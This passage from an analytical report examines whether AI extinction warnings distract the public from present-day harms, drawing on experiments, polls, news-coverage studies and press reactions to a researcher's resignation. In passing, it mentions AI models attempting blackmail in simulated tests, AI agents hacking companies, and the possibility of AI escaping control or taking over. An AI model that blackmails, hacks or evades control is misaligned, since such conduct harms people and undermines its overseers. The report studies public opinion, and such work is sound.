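Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on everyday harms and designing the resulting laws so that they also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection. They concede that such a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots. In their experiment, people responded to concerns about jobs and children, which supports campaigning on everyday harms, but the experiment did not test whether that response would carry over to rules on more powerful systems.

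### The audience at Harvard

The March 2026 survey at Harvard measured how much an hour of argument changed people's minds about extinction. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly using objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

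Two surveys asked attendees how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of them, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

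These people had chosen to attend an evening event on the subject, and 93% of them already agreed at least somewhat with the statement about a global priority before Soares spoke. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. About 180 people attended the event, so half are missing from the comparison, and those who found the argument unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in a second form. The fall among self-described experts came from two people out of ten, so it is weak evidence that knowledge makes people more sceptical.

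The study also had no control group. Some people may have given a higher figure because they sensed that the speaker wanted them to, or because the first survey had made them think about the question. To separate these influences from the effect of the arguments, Kestin and Soares could have given a random half of the audience the second survey before the talk, or sent some people to a lecture on another subject.

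The survey's main limitation as a test of the distraction hypothesis is that it had no question about present-day harms. An attendee who left more worried about extinction might have become less interested in biased software, more interested, or neither. Other studies of persuasion leave the same question open. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. These results are useful to people campaigning about extinction risk, but support for "regulation" could mean support for rules on hiring software, a ban on superintelligence, or both.

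### Messages that contain both claims

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, but one part of the experiment used a mixed message. The researchers randomly gave most of their 815 participants neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without such wording. They gave another 97 people what they called the Doomsday packet, to check that reading could change opinions at all in one sitting.

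The packet combined excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models attempted blackmail. The *Times* article moves from misinformation to jobs to a risk to humanity within a few sentences. The Center for AI Safety paper uses the example of social media algorithms promoting extreme content to explain how a much more powerful AI might pursue the wrong goal. The packet therefore presented current harms alongside extinction risk and used evidence about present systems to support a claim about future ones.

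Among people who read it, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while ratings in the four neutral groups rose slightly. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, while it rose in every neutral group. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they did not. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and about 147,000 for AI's effect on society.

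Views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change overall. The data were seven times more probable if views had stayed the same than if they had changed, although the result for the one question about AI putting human experts out of work was inconclusive. The questions covered what AI would be able to do in 10 or 20 years and whether people would want it as a doctor or teacher. They did not measure how worried people were about losing jobs, so the result is not evidence that the talk of catastrophe drew attention away from the passage on employment.

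Agreement with statements about losing control of AI seemed to fall by 0.14 points, but Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme. One was that humans might be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell more in the neutral groups, by 0.29 to 0.75 points, so the packet may have made its readers more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

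These results count against the idea that a mixed warning makes people dismiss the whole subject. But they cannot show whether mixing helped or hurt, because no group read only the packet's section on present-day harms or only its section on extreme risks. Readers might have changed their minds just as much after reading either section alone, or more after reading a version that kept the two separate.

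Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) comes closer to how campaigners combine the claims. The researchers began with people's existing worries about AI, planned to "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turned to the need for regulation. This is conflation in one of the senses used here, because it deliberately uses the credibility of one claim to support another. In the first round of focus groups, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and participants regarded the future dangers as conjecture. For the second round, the researchers replaced the three executives with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the researchers judged that the change had a sizable persuasive effect.

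The two rounds suggest that a documented incident persuades people better than famous names do. Both scripts started with present-day worries, and the researchers compared neither with a script about catastrophe alone, so the results do not show that this opening made the message work. A listener horrified by the incident may also overlook how little it shows about extinction.

Researchers have also tested messages about single present-day harms. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating it. Comparing such a result with the one for the Doomsday packet cannot show the effect of mixing, because the participants, texts and questions were all different. That effect remains untested, and measuring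 it would take a single experiment that includes every version of the message.

### An experiment that would test mixing

Such an experiment needs five randomly assigned groups. Suppose the present-day harm is hiring software that rejects qualified women, and the extinction claim is that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Afterwards, participants can sign one, both or neither of two petitions, one for audits of hiring software and one for stricter containment of powerful models. The percentages in this table are invented.

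| Group | Text | Sign hiring petition | Sign containment petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An unrelated subject | 20% | 12% |
| Present harm alone | Hiring software | 30% | 12% |
| Extinction alone | Loss of control | 20% | 18% |
| Separated | Both, each with its own evidence, timing and remedy | 29% | 18% |
| Mixed | Both, run together as one danger | 24% | 15% |

Researchers would test for distraction by comparing the extinction group with the control group. In this example, 20% of each group sign the hiring petition, so there is no distraction. Comparing the separated text with the text on hiring alone measures the effect of placing an extinction claim beside a present-day one, which here lowers signing by one percentage point. The effect of conflation is the difference between the mixed and separated texts. With these numbers, mixing would weaken both claims, lowering signing by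 five points for the hiring petition and three for the containment petition.

If support for the hiring petition were instead 24% in both the separated and the mixed groups, the extinction claim would be reducing support even when the writer kept it separate. Campaigners against discrimination would then do better to leave it out. If the mixed text won as much support for both causes as the separated one, critics could object to mixing only on grounds of accuracy.

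The comparison works only if the mixed and separated texts contain the same facts and are equally long. The separated version would give each claim its own heading and tell readers that they can accept one without the other. The mixed version would use one label for both claims, alternate between them, and present the hiring software as evidence that AI may escape human control. The texts on a single claim would need neutral material about AI to match the others in length. Repeating the experiment with other harms, such as deepfakes, would test whether the result depends on the example.

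To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 24% and 29% at the usual 5% significance threshold, the experiment would need about 1,200 people in each group, or 6,000 altogether. For a difference between 15% and 18%, it would need about 2,400 in each group, or 12,000 altogether, which is more than took part in all three Zurich experiments combined.

Researchers should ask participants to say in their own words what worries them about AI before mentioning any particular harm. That order would show whether participants had stopped thinking about an issue. Researchers should also ask how believable each claim was and how much participants trusted the writer, then repeat the questions two weeks later. If trust falls, doubt about one claim has probably spread to the other. If trust holds but people sign fewer petitions, it is more likely that the issue has become less of a priority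 for them.

A small average effect could still hide large effects in opposite directions. If the earlier reasoning about trust is right, an extinction warning should lower a writer's credibility with people who think only cranks issue such warnings, and raise it with people who associate them with experts. If the two groups are about the same size, these changes could cancel out. So researchers should ask about these attitudes before participants read anything, and could also vary who makes the claims. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, published data from a Chinese experiment that similarly attributed information about visible or invisible AI risks to six kinds of source, including scientists, governments and AI companies.

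Researchers could also use the same five texts to study institutions by recruiting legislative staff or editors. They could ask the staff to divide ten committee hearings among AI problems, or the editors to choose four stories from a list of twelve. These choices would replace the petitions. They would still be hypothetical, but participants could no longer give everything a high rating.

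## Opinion polls before and after the extinction warnings of September 2026

The Zurich experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines about extinction. In September 2026 Americans saw weeks of such headlines, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. If extinction warnings make people less concerned about present-day harms, polls taken afterward should show less worry about jobs, privacy and daily life than earlier ones. The best comparison, a question one pollster asked in both March and September, shows almost no change.

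### One question, asked three times

Quinnipiac University has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. For its poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March and repeated several questions from April 2025. The university released its next results under the same title on 30 September.

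| AI in day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm was two points lower in September than in March, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed". The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the real change could be between a fall of almost seven points and a rise of almost three. Concern about daily life may have fallen slightly, but it clearly did not collapse.

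The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the 11 months to March. At that rate it would have reached about 61% by September, eight points above the actual figure, and a defender of the distraction hypothesis could cite that gap as support. But two polls are weak evidence of a trend, and the earlier rise may have had a cause that was running out. The share with no opinion fell by seven points over the same 11 months, to only 11%, so many people were probably making up their minds for the first time.

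The six months between the two 2026 polls are a bigger problem, because the warnings came only in the last few weeks of that period. Concern could have climbed all summer and then dropped in September. The Hugging Face break-in and the election campaign's arguments over data centres also gave people new reasons to worry about AI, which could have offset any drop caused by the warnings.

More frequent polling would make it easier to compare opinion before and after the warnings. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from two national surveys, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. A third survey in the autumn would come only a few months after the second, and the first two would show which way opinion was already moving. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their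 jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, and that most surveys cover a single point in time.

### Jobs, privacy, data centres and the pace of AI

The available figures on more specific worries come from different questions, and often from different pollsters. Wording alone can change the answers a lot. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About ten days later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select all the feelings they had about advances in AI from a list, and 47% selected "concerned".

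Questions about jobs vary almost as much. In March, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. In May, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,549 adult citizens for the *Economist*, and 51% were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depended on. YouGov asked about more people's jobs and included respondents without work, so the 21-point difference doesn't show that worry about jobs rose between March and May.

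The four comparisons in the next table have the same weakness. The October figures come from an Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, conducted between 9 and 13 October and reported in KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). The late September figure comes from an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points and reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). AP-NORC is a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

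| Subject | Before the warnings | After the warnings began |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 70% expect fewer job opportunities (March) | 65% fear significant job losses (October) |
| Privacy and security | 83% are concerned about technology's effect on personal privacy (March) | 73% see a high risk that AI leads to hacking of secure systems (October) |
| Data centres | 65% oppose an AI data centre in their community (March) | 66% oppose building new data centres (October) |
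| Pace of AI | 71% say too fast (May) | 64% say too fast (late September) |

Three of the four figures are lower after the warnings. Differences in question wording explain at least part of the drop, though someone could cite it as evidence that the warnings distracted people from present-day harms. "Significant job losses" is a stronger claim than fewer job opportunities, so fewer people would be likely to agree with it. YouGov's privacy question was about technology in general, while the October question was about the security of computer systems. The data-centre figures moved in the opposite direction. Ipsos found that opposition grew when people considered a data centre in their own community, so the October figure most comparable to Quinnipiac's March question would be above 66%.

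The figures on pace look the most alike, yet even they show the risk of comparing different pollsters' results. If the extinction warnings had any effect, they should have made more people think that AI was moving too fast, so a seven-point fall in the month of the warnings is more likely to come from a difference between the polls than from distraction. The age patterns support this. In May, YouGov found that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, against 64% of adults under 30. In September, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. Old and young are unlikely to have changed places in four months. YouGov pays people who sign up to its panel, whereas AP-NORC draws a random sample, which may account for some of the difference.

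People still worried about jobs while extinction was in the news. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that the public is concerned about AI taking jobs and also worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

### Belief, worry and salience

Polls about extinction measure at least three things: how likely people think it is that AI will destroy humanity (belief), how much the possibility troubles them (worry), and how much priority they give it (salience).

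The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. From 13 to 15 September, within days of the first warnings, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The margin of error was 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac asked about worry later in the month.

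| What the poll measured | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, June | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% say likely |
| Belief, September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% say at least moderate |
| Worry, September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Salience, June | Respondent's two top issues | 6% name AI |

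The difference between June's 27% and September's 63% may not reflect a rise in belief. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% could reasonably call it unlikely in June and a moderate risk in September. Even the 37% who chose "almost certain" or "significant" can't be fairly compared with June's 27%, because the September question was about what AI *could* do and the June question was about what was likely to happen. The words "could potentially" in Quinnipiac's question also make it easy to express concern. In YouGov's March survey, only 41% said they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race.

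In The Argument's figures, thinking that AI would probably end humanity had hardly any connection with naming AI as a top issue. Out of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction likely, and 25 of those did not name AI. The remaining two were about 7% of that group. Of the other 73 voters, four named AI, or about 5%. Because the published percentages are rounded, the number who both thought extinction likely and named AI could be anywhere from about one to three, so the difference between 7% and 5% means little.

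Each voter could choose only two answers, and someone may think extinction likely but far off, or beyond anyone's power to prevent. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota. He brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everyone, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". But his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his.

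With present-day harms, too, many people expect a problem without worrying that it will affect them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, more than 70% of employed people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 30% were concerned about their own. Extinction may have low salience because people treat it like many other large dangers that have not yet reached them. Its low salience does not by itself show that people have lumped it together with lesser problems or stopped trusting those who warn of it.

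The low figure for AI as a whole also matters for the distraction hypothesis. If only 6% of voters rank any aspect of AI among their top two issues, concern about extinction can take little priority away from biased software or deepfakes. Both compete mainly with subjects outside AI. But The Argument's poll predates September, and the warnings may have raised AI's ranking since then. Checking this would require asking voters for their top two issues again.

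Headlines about these polls often confuse the three measures. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) bases its title on Politico's question about risk, which did not ask whether respondents were frightened. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) counts people who were only somewhat concerned as fearful. Jain's title understates concern, because voters who rank AI third may still care about it.

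People's policy choices suggest that many are not firm in their belief that AI will cause human extinction. When Politico's pollsters asked whether to pause or continue AI development, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. If most of the 73% who said they were concerned about human survival had expected to die, more would presumably have chosen to stop.

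### Harm by people and harm by machines

Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Even at the height of the warnings about rogue AI, 52% chose use by humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. The question didn't separate present harms from extreme ones, so the result isn't evidence that people worry more about present-day harms, though critics of extinction warnings might read it that way. The first category includes both a fraudster who clones a voice and a terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help, and the second includes agents that have already hacked into companies.

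AP-NORC came closer to comparing the two subjects when it asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. If both figures are close to 80%, at least about 60% of adults must have given both answers, because only about 20% withheld that rating from each aim. Most Americans therefore do not care about one aim at the expense of the other.

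The question's wording and rating scale limit what can be concluded from this. "Human control" may suggest runaway superintelligence to one person and a human official checking benefit decisions to another. People could also call every aim very important, as on any rating scale. They did distinguish between the aims to some extent, since only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

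Respondents agreed even more widely on safeguards. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, although the question did not specify what the standards would test.

### Distrust of the companies that give the warnings

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. This included 45% who had no trust at all and 29% who had not so much. Only 3% had a lot. If people judged extinction warnings mainly by how much they trust the executives who give them, we would expect most people to have dismissed the danger.

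In the same poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted AI's leaders, so at least 47% must have felt both. They may have heard about the danger from academics or from people like Coxon, who had left the industry. Distrust can also be a reason for worry, because someone who doubts a company's honesty is unlikely to rely on it to contain a dangerous model.

When Politico asked about the motives of AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity, about half of respondents thought the leaders believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Suspicion of marketing is a minority view, despite its prominence in essays on the subject. The two polls are compatible, since people can believe an executive is sincere without trusting him to run a dangerous project. But neither poll shows whether the warnings changed trust in the companies.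 Measuring that would have required asking the same question earlier in the year. The questions also didn't cover the researchers who document wrongful arrests or biased software, whose credibility is what critics of mixing present-day harms with extinction claims want to protect.

### Party and age

Some evidence suggests that the politicisation Critch and Krueger feared has begun. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals are now 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned, after being three points less likely in 2023. Because the comparison covers three years, September's warnings cannot explain all of the change.

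But other polls suggest that extinction divides Americans less than AI in general does. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, a gap of ten points, although Trump had played down such fears. According to Landymore, the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. When Quinnipiac asked about AI in general in March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned, a gap of 21 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for the *Economist* from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points. These last two questions differ too much to show whether the gap on AI in general grew, but it clearly existed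 before the warnings.

Democrats and Republicans also share some concerns about present-day harms. AP-NORC found that similar shares of each gave priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control, whereas Democrats were more likely to prioritise limiting environmental damage. Adding job losses to a warning about extinction is therefore unlikely to put off many Republicans. Adding data centres' use of water and electricity may put off more, though that too is a guess, because Republicans may object to a nearby data centre for reasons they would not call environmental. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of people who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason.

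Young people are the most pessimistic about work. In March, 81% of Generation Z adults (born in 1997 or later) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. In the October Ipsos poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Politico found concern about extinction across age groups. Young adults may be the audience most willing to hear about job losses and extinction together. That would fit Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, in which 18- to 24-year-olds rated existential risk relatively well.

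## News coverage of extinction warnings and present harms

Studies that count articles can help test whether extinction warnings pushed present-day harms out of the news, which polls cannot show. The largest studies suggest that extinction was a minor subject in AI news up to autumn 2024, when their samples end. No comparable count exists yet for September 2026, so the evidence on that month comes from individual news reports, many of them about a single resignation.

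### What the counts include

The largest sample is in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, a language model, list the negative effects of AI mentioned in each article and sort them into categories. At least one negative effect appeared in 16,312 articles.

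| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, distorted body image | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control leading to war | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, loss of biodiversity | 1.9% |

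An article could fall into several categories. Economic harms such as job losses appeared in about 25% of the articles and discrimination in 13%, so both got more coverage than existential risk, even though the period included the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Extinction did not dominate AI news in those years, but it could still have displaced other stories for a few weeks in the spring of 2023, which a single total for 34 months would hide. Discrimination might also have appeared in more than 13% of articles without the warnings.

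The categories don't quite match the division between extinction claims and present-day harms, either. "Existential" includes a loss of control that leads to war, so the share for extinction alone is probably below 7%. "Societal" includes forecasts, such as AI trading too complex for anyone to understand, so some of the 51% is not about present-day harm. In some categories, more than a third of GPT-4o's labels differed from human readers' labels, though it usually chose a plausible alternative. Because of paywalls and dead links, the researchers could read only about a quarter of the articles they had selected.

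The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) shows how the choice of categories affects the results. It covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period, but uses a list of seven risks that puts extinction and ordinary product failures under one heading. Of the American articles, 20% came under that heading, nearly three times the worldwide share for existential risk in the other study, so the 20% should not be read as coverage of extinction alone. Within it, right-wing American outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-wing ones wrote about unreliable products, such as a chatbot with safeguards that users could easily break.

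More surprisingly, discrimination appeared in a larger share of articles from right-wing American outlets (36%) than from left-wing ones (25%). Right-wing outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-wing ones reported on mortgage software that turned down people of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. A conservative who dislikes talk of algorithmic bias may therefore be objecting to the usual examples rather than the subject.

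Other recent studies do not separate the two kinds of claim. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to write the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to five points once the researchers allowed for negative tone. They estimated that North American news was more negative about other subjects than about AI, with 41% of articles on other subjects negative, compared with 33% of those on AI.

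Piper and Pearman group risk, harm, ethics and regulation together as "caution", so a story about biased software and one about extinction would both fall into that category. The words most typical of the North American morals included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". These fit present-day harms better than extinction, but single words are weak evidence of what an article was about.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that they emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. A 2018 British study, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that the press depended heavily on the industry, with nearly 60% of articles on AI concerning its products, initiatives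 or announcements. If newspapers have neglected people harmed by AI, product launches may have displaced more of that coverage than extinction warnings did.

Some researchers use news reports as a record of incidents. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A unified ontological and explainable framework for decoding AI risks*, classified incidents by psychological, physical and economic harm and by violations of privacy and equal rights. Because an incident database contains only events that have happened, it can show which present-day harms reach the news, but not how much attention they get compared with extinction warnings.

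*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews. It reports that there is still little large-scale research on AI discourse, and cites a more useful scheme by Fabrizio Gilardi, who co-ran the Zurich experiments, and others. The scheme separates narratives about existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and the wish to accelerate AI. To measure how common conflation is in the news, researchers would also need to record whether articles that discuss both kinds of danger treat them as one.

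### Arguments about extinction and arguments about jobs

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of counting articles. Their source was 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview programme with many guests from the AI industry, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break guests' statements about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. Each premise was a statement of current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They then used the models to pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and look for the premises on which each pair actually differed.

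On existential risk, 40% of these root disagreements were about causes and 26% about forecasts. On jobs, 38% were about causes and 48% about forecasts. Disputes over current facts were less common, at 19% for existential risk and 8% for jobs. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared, whether new work will appear without government help, and how urgently to act.

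Arguments about future unemployment resemble arguments about extinction more than the usual contrast between real and speculative harms suggests, but different evidence would settle them. The history of automation is relevant to Altman and Dalio's dispute, but it is almost no help in judging whether an AI could escape human control. A journalist who presents both as one argument between optimists and pessimists hides that difference in evidence from readers.

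In debates over AI companionship, guests disagreed more about what counts as genuine human connection, although the sample was too small to be sure. The podcast is also a narrow source. Its guests may rarely dispute current facts because they come from similar circles, and the study's three topics did not include discrimination or deepfakes, where people often dispute what happened.

### From a resignation to 150 million views

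On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive report on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon posted his own statement on X about 20 minutes later. He was 27 and had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, all but a few months of it at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had over 150 million views by Thursday afternoon, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

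In the most quoted sentence, Coxon claims that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic were well placed to confirm that builders believe this, and largely did. Marks added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Their agreement is good evidence that fear of extinction is common among Anthropic's safety researchers, but not much evidence that the fear is justified. The title of Forlini's article misses this distinction and attributes the claim that AI could kill everyone to Coxon.

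Hubinger also did not confirm Coxon's date. His estimate of more than 10% was for "the next decade", which runs to 2036, while the end of the decade is about four years away. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about four of the ten percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger is worried about future superintelligence, so his own figure for 2030 may be even lower. Reports that he had backed Coxon's claim were right about the danger but could easily mislead readers about the timing.

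CNN and Fox interviewed Coxon the next day. According to a post from the Fox programme, he warned that without a slowdown, self-improving AI might be able to take over the world by 2030. A takeover would be an existential catastrophe, but people might survive it, so Fox's audience heard a somewhat different claim from the one on X. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, also used more careful terms. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, after which most people could die.

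On Thursday the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warning. He called such talk a "doom loop" that people easily fall into, and described Coxon's post as a well-written collection of existing fears. He thought markets, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could deal with the potential harms. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* doesn't report any explanation from him of how these would stop a model from escaping control. It reports that his department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. The dispute and the move are useful context for his remarks, but they don't make him wrong.

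After Coxon's warning, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the industry's continuing enthusiasm. It quoted Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who greeted OpenAI's new Astra model with the words "AGI has arrived". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The article also reported President Trump's remarks on the importance of being ahead of China.

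### Evidence and motives

Some journalists objected to what Coxon had left out. Forlini complained that he named no project to shut down, published no emails or screenshots, and proposed no legislation. She quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he revealed nothing new about their conduct. This is a fair description of the post. Coxon did mention one possible remedy, a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, but he gave officials nothing to investigate. Forlini still thought the post valuable because it might encourage other researchers to speak.

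Others attacked Coxon's motives. In 2026 the conservative site The Daily Wire called his resignation "an op", meaning a planned influence operation, and theorized that Anthropic wanted to frighten the government into regulations that would eliminate its competitors. It pointed to his short time at Anthropic, the newspaper exclusive, and the officers of three AI policy groups who shared his post within 15 minutes. All three groups had links to funding from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. In 2023, Columbia Journalism Review had quoted the linguist Emily Bender making a similar charge against AI executives, whom she compared to people who shout "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias.

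Coxon's finances are evidence against part of this. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still owns shares in OpenAI, which could rise if fear made AI in general look more powerful, or fall if governments acted on his warning. He had also accused OpenAI by name of irresponsible behaviour. On balance, the forfeited shares make a financial motive less likely but do not rule it out.

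Coxon denied on Fox that he had coordinated with anyone, but the *Journal* exclusive shows that he had planned the announcement to some extent, as people who leave a company in protest often do. Staff at groups that campaign about AI risk would be expected to share such a post quickly, whoever funded them. The coordination theory also fits poorly with some of the consequences. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called for Anthropic's stock-market listing to stop until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, which a company weeks from its listing would hardly have wanted.

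### "Doom" and 10% in five outlets

American outlets reported the same resignation very differently. The table compares articles from Axios, Fortune, the Associated Press (AP), the technology site Gizmodo and The Daily Wire.

| Outlet | What "doom" or the danger covers | What 10% means | Present-day harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Misuse, loss of control, runaway self-improvement | Uncertainty inside AI companies, a safety alarm outside | Break-ins; jobs, power bills and data centres in the last line |
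| Fortune | Mostly extinction, sometimes "catastrophe" | A personal estimate, close to a survey result | Break-ins; jobs and data centres as reasons people listened |
| AP | Loss of control and a threat to human life | No figure | Break-ins only |
| Gizmodo | No definition | No figure | Break-ins only, in passing |
| The Daily Wire | Hacking, weapons, loss of privacy and jobs | Quotes the figure without explaining it | At length, as parts of one danger |

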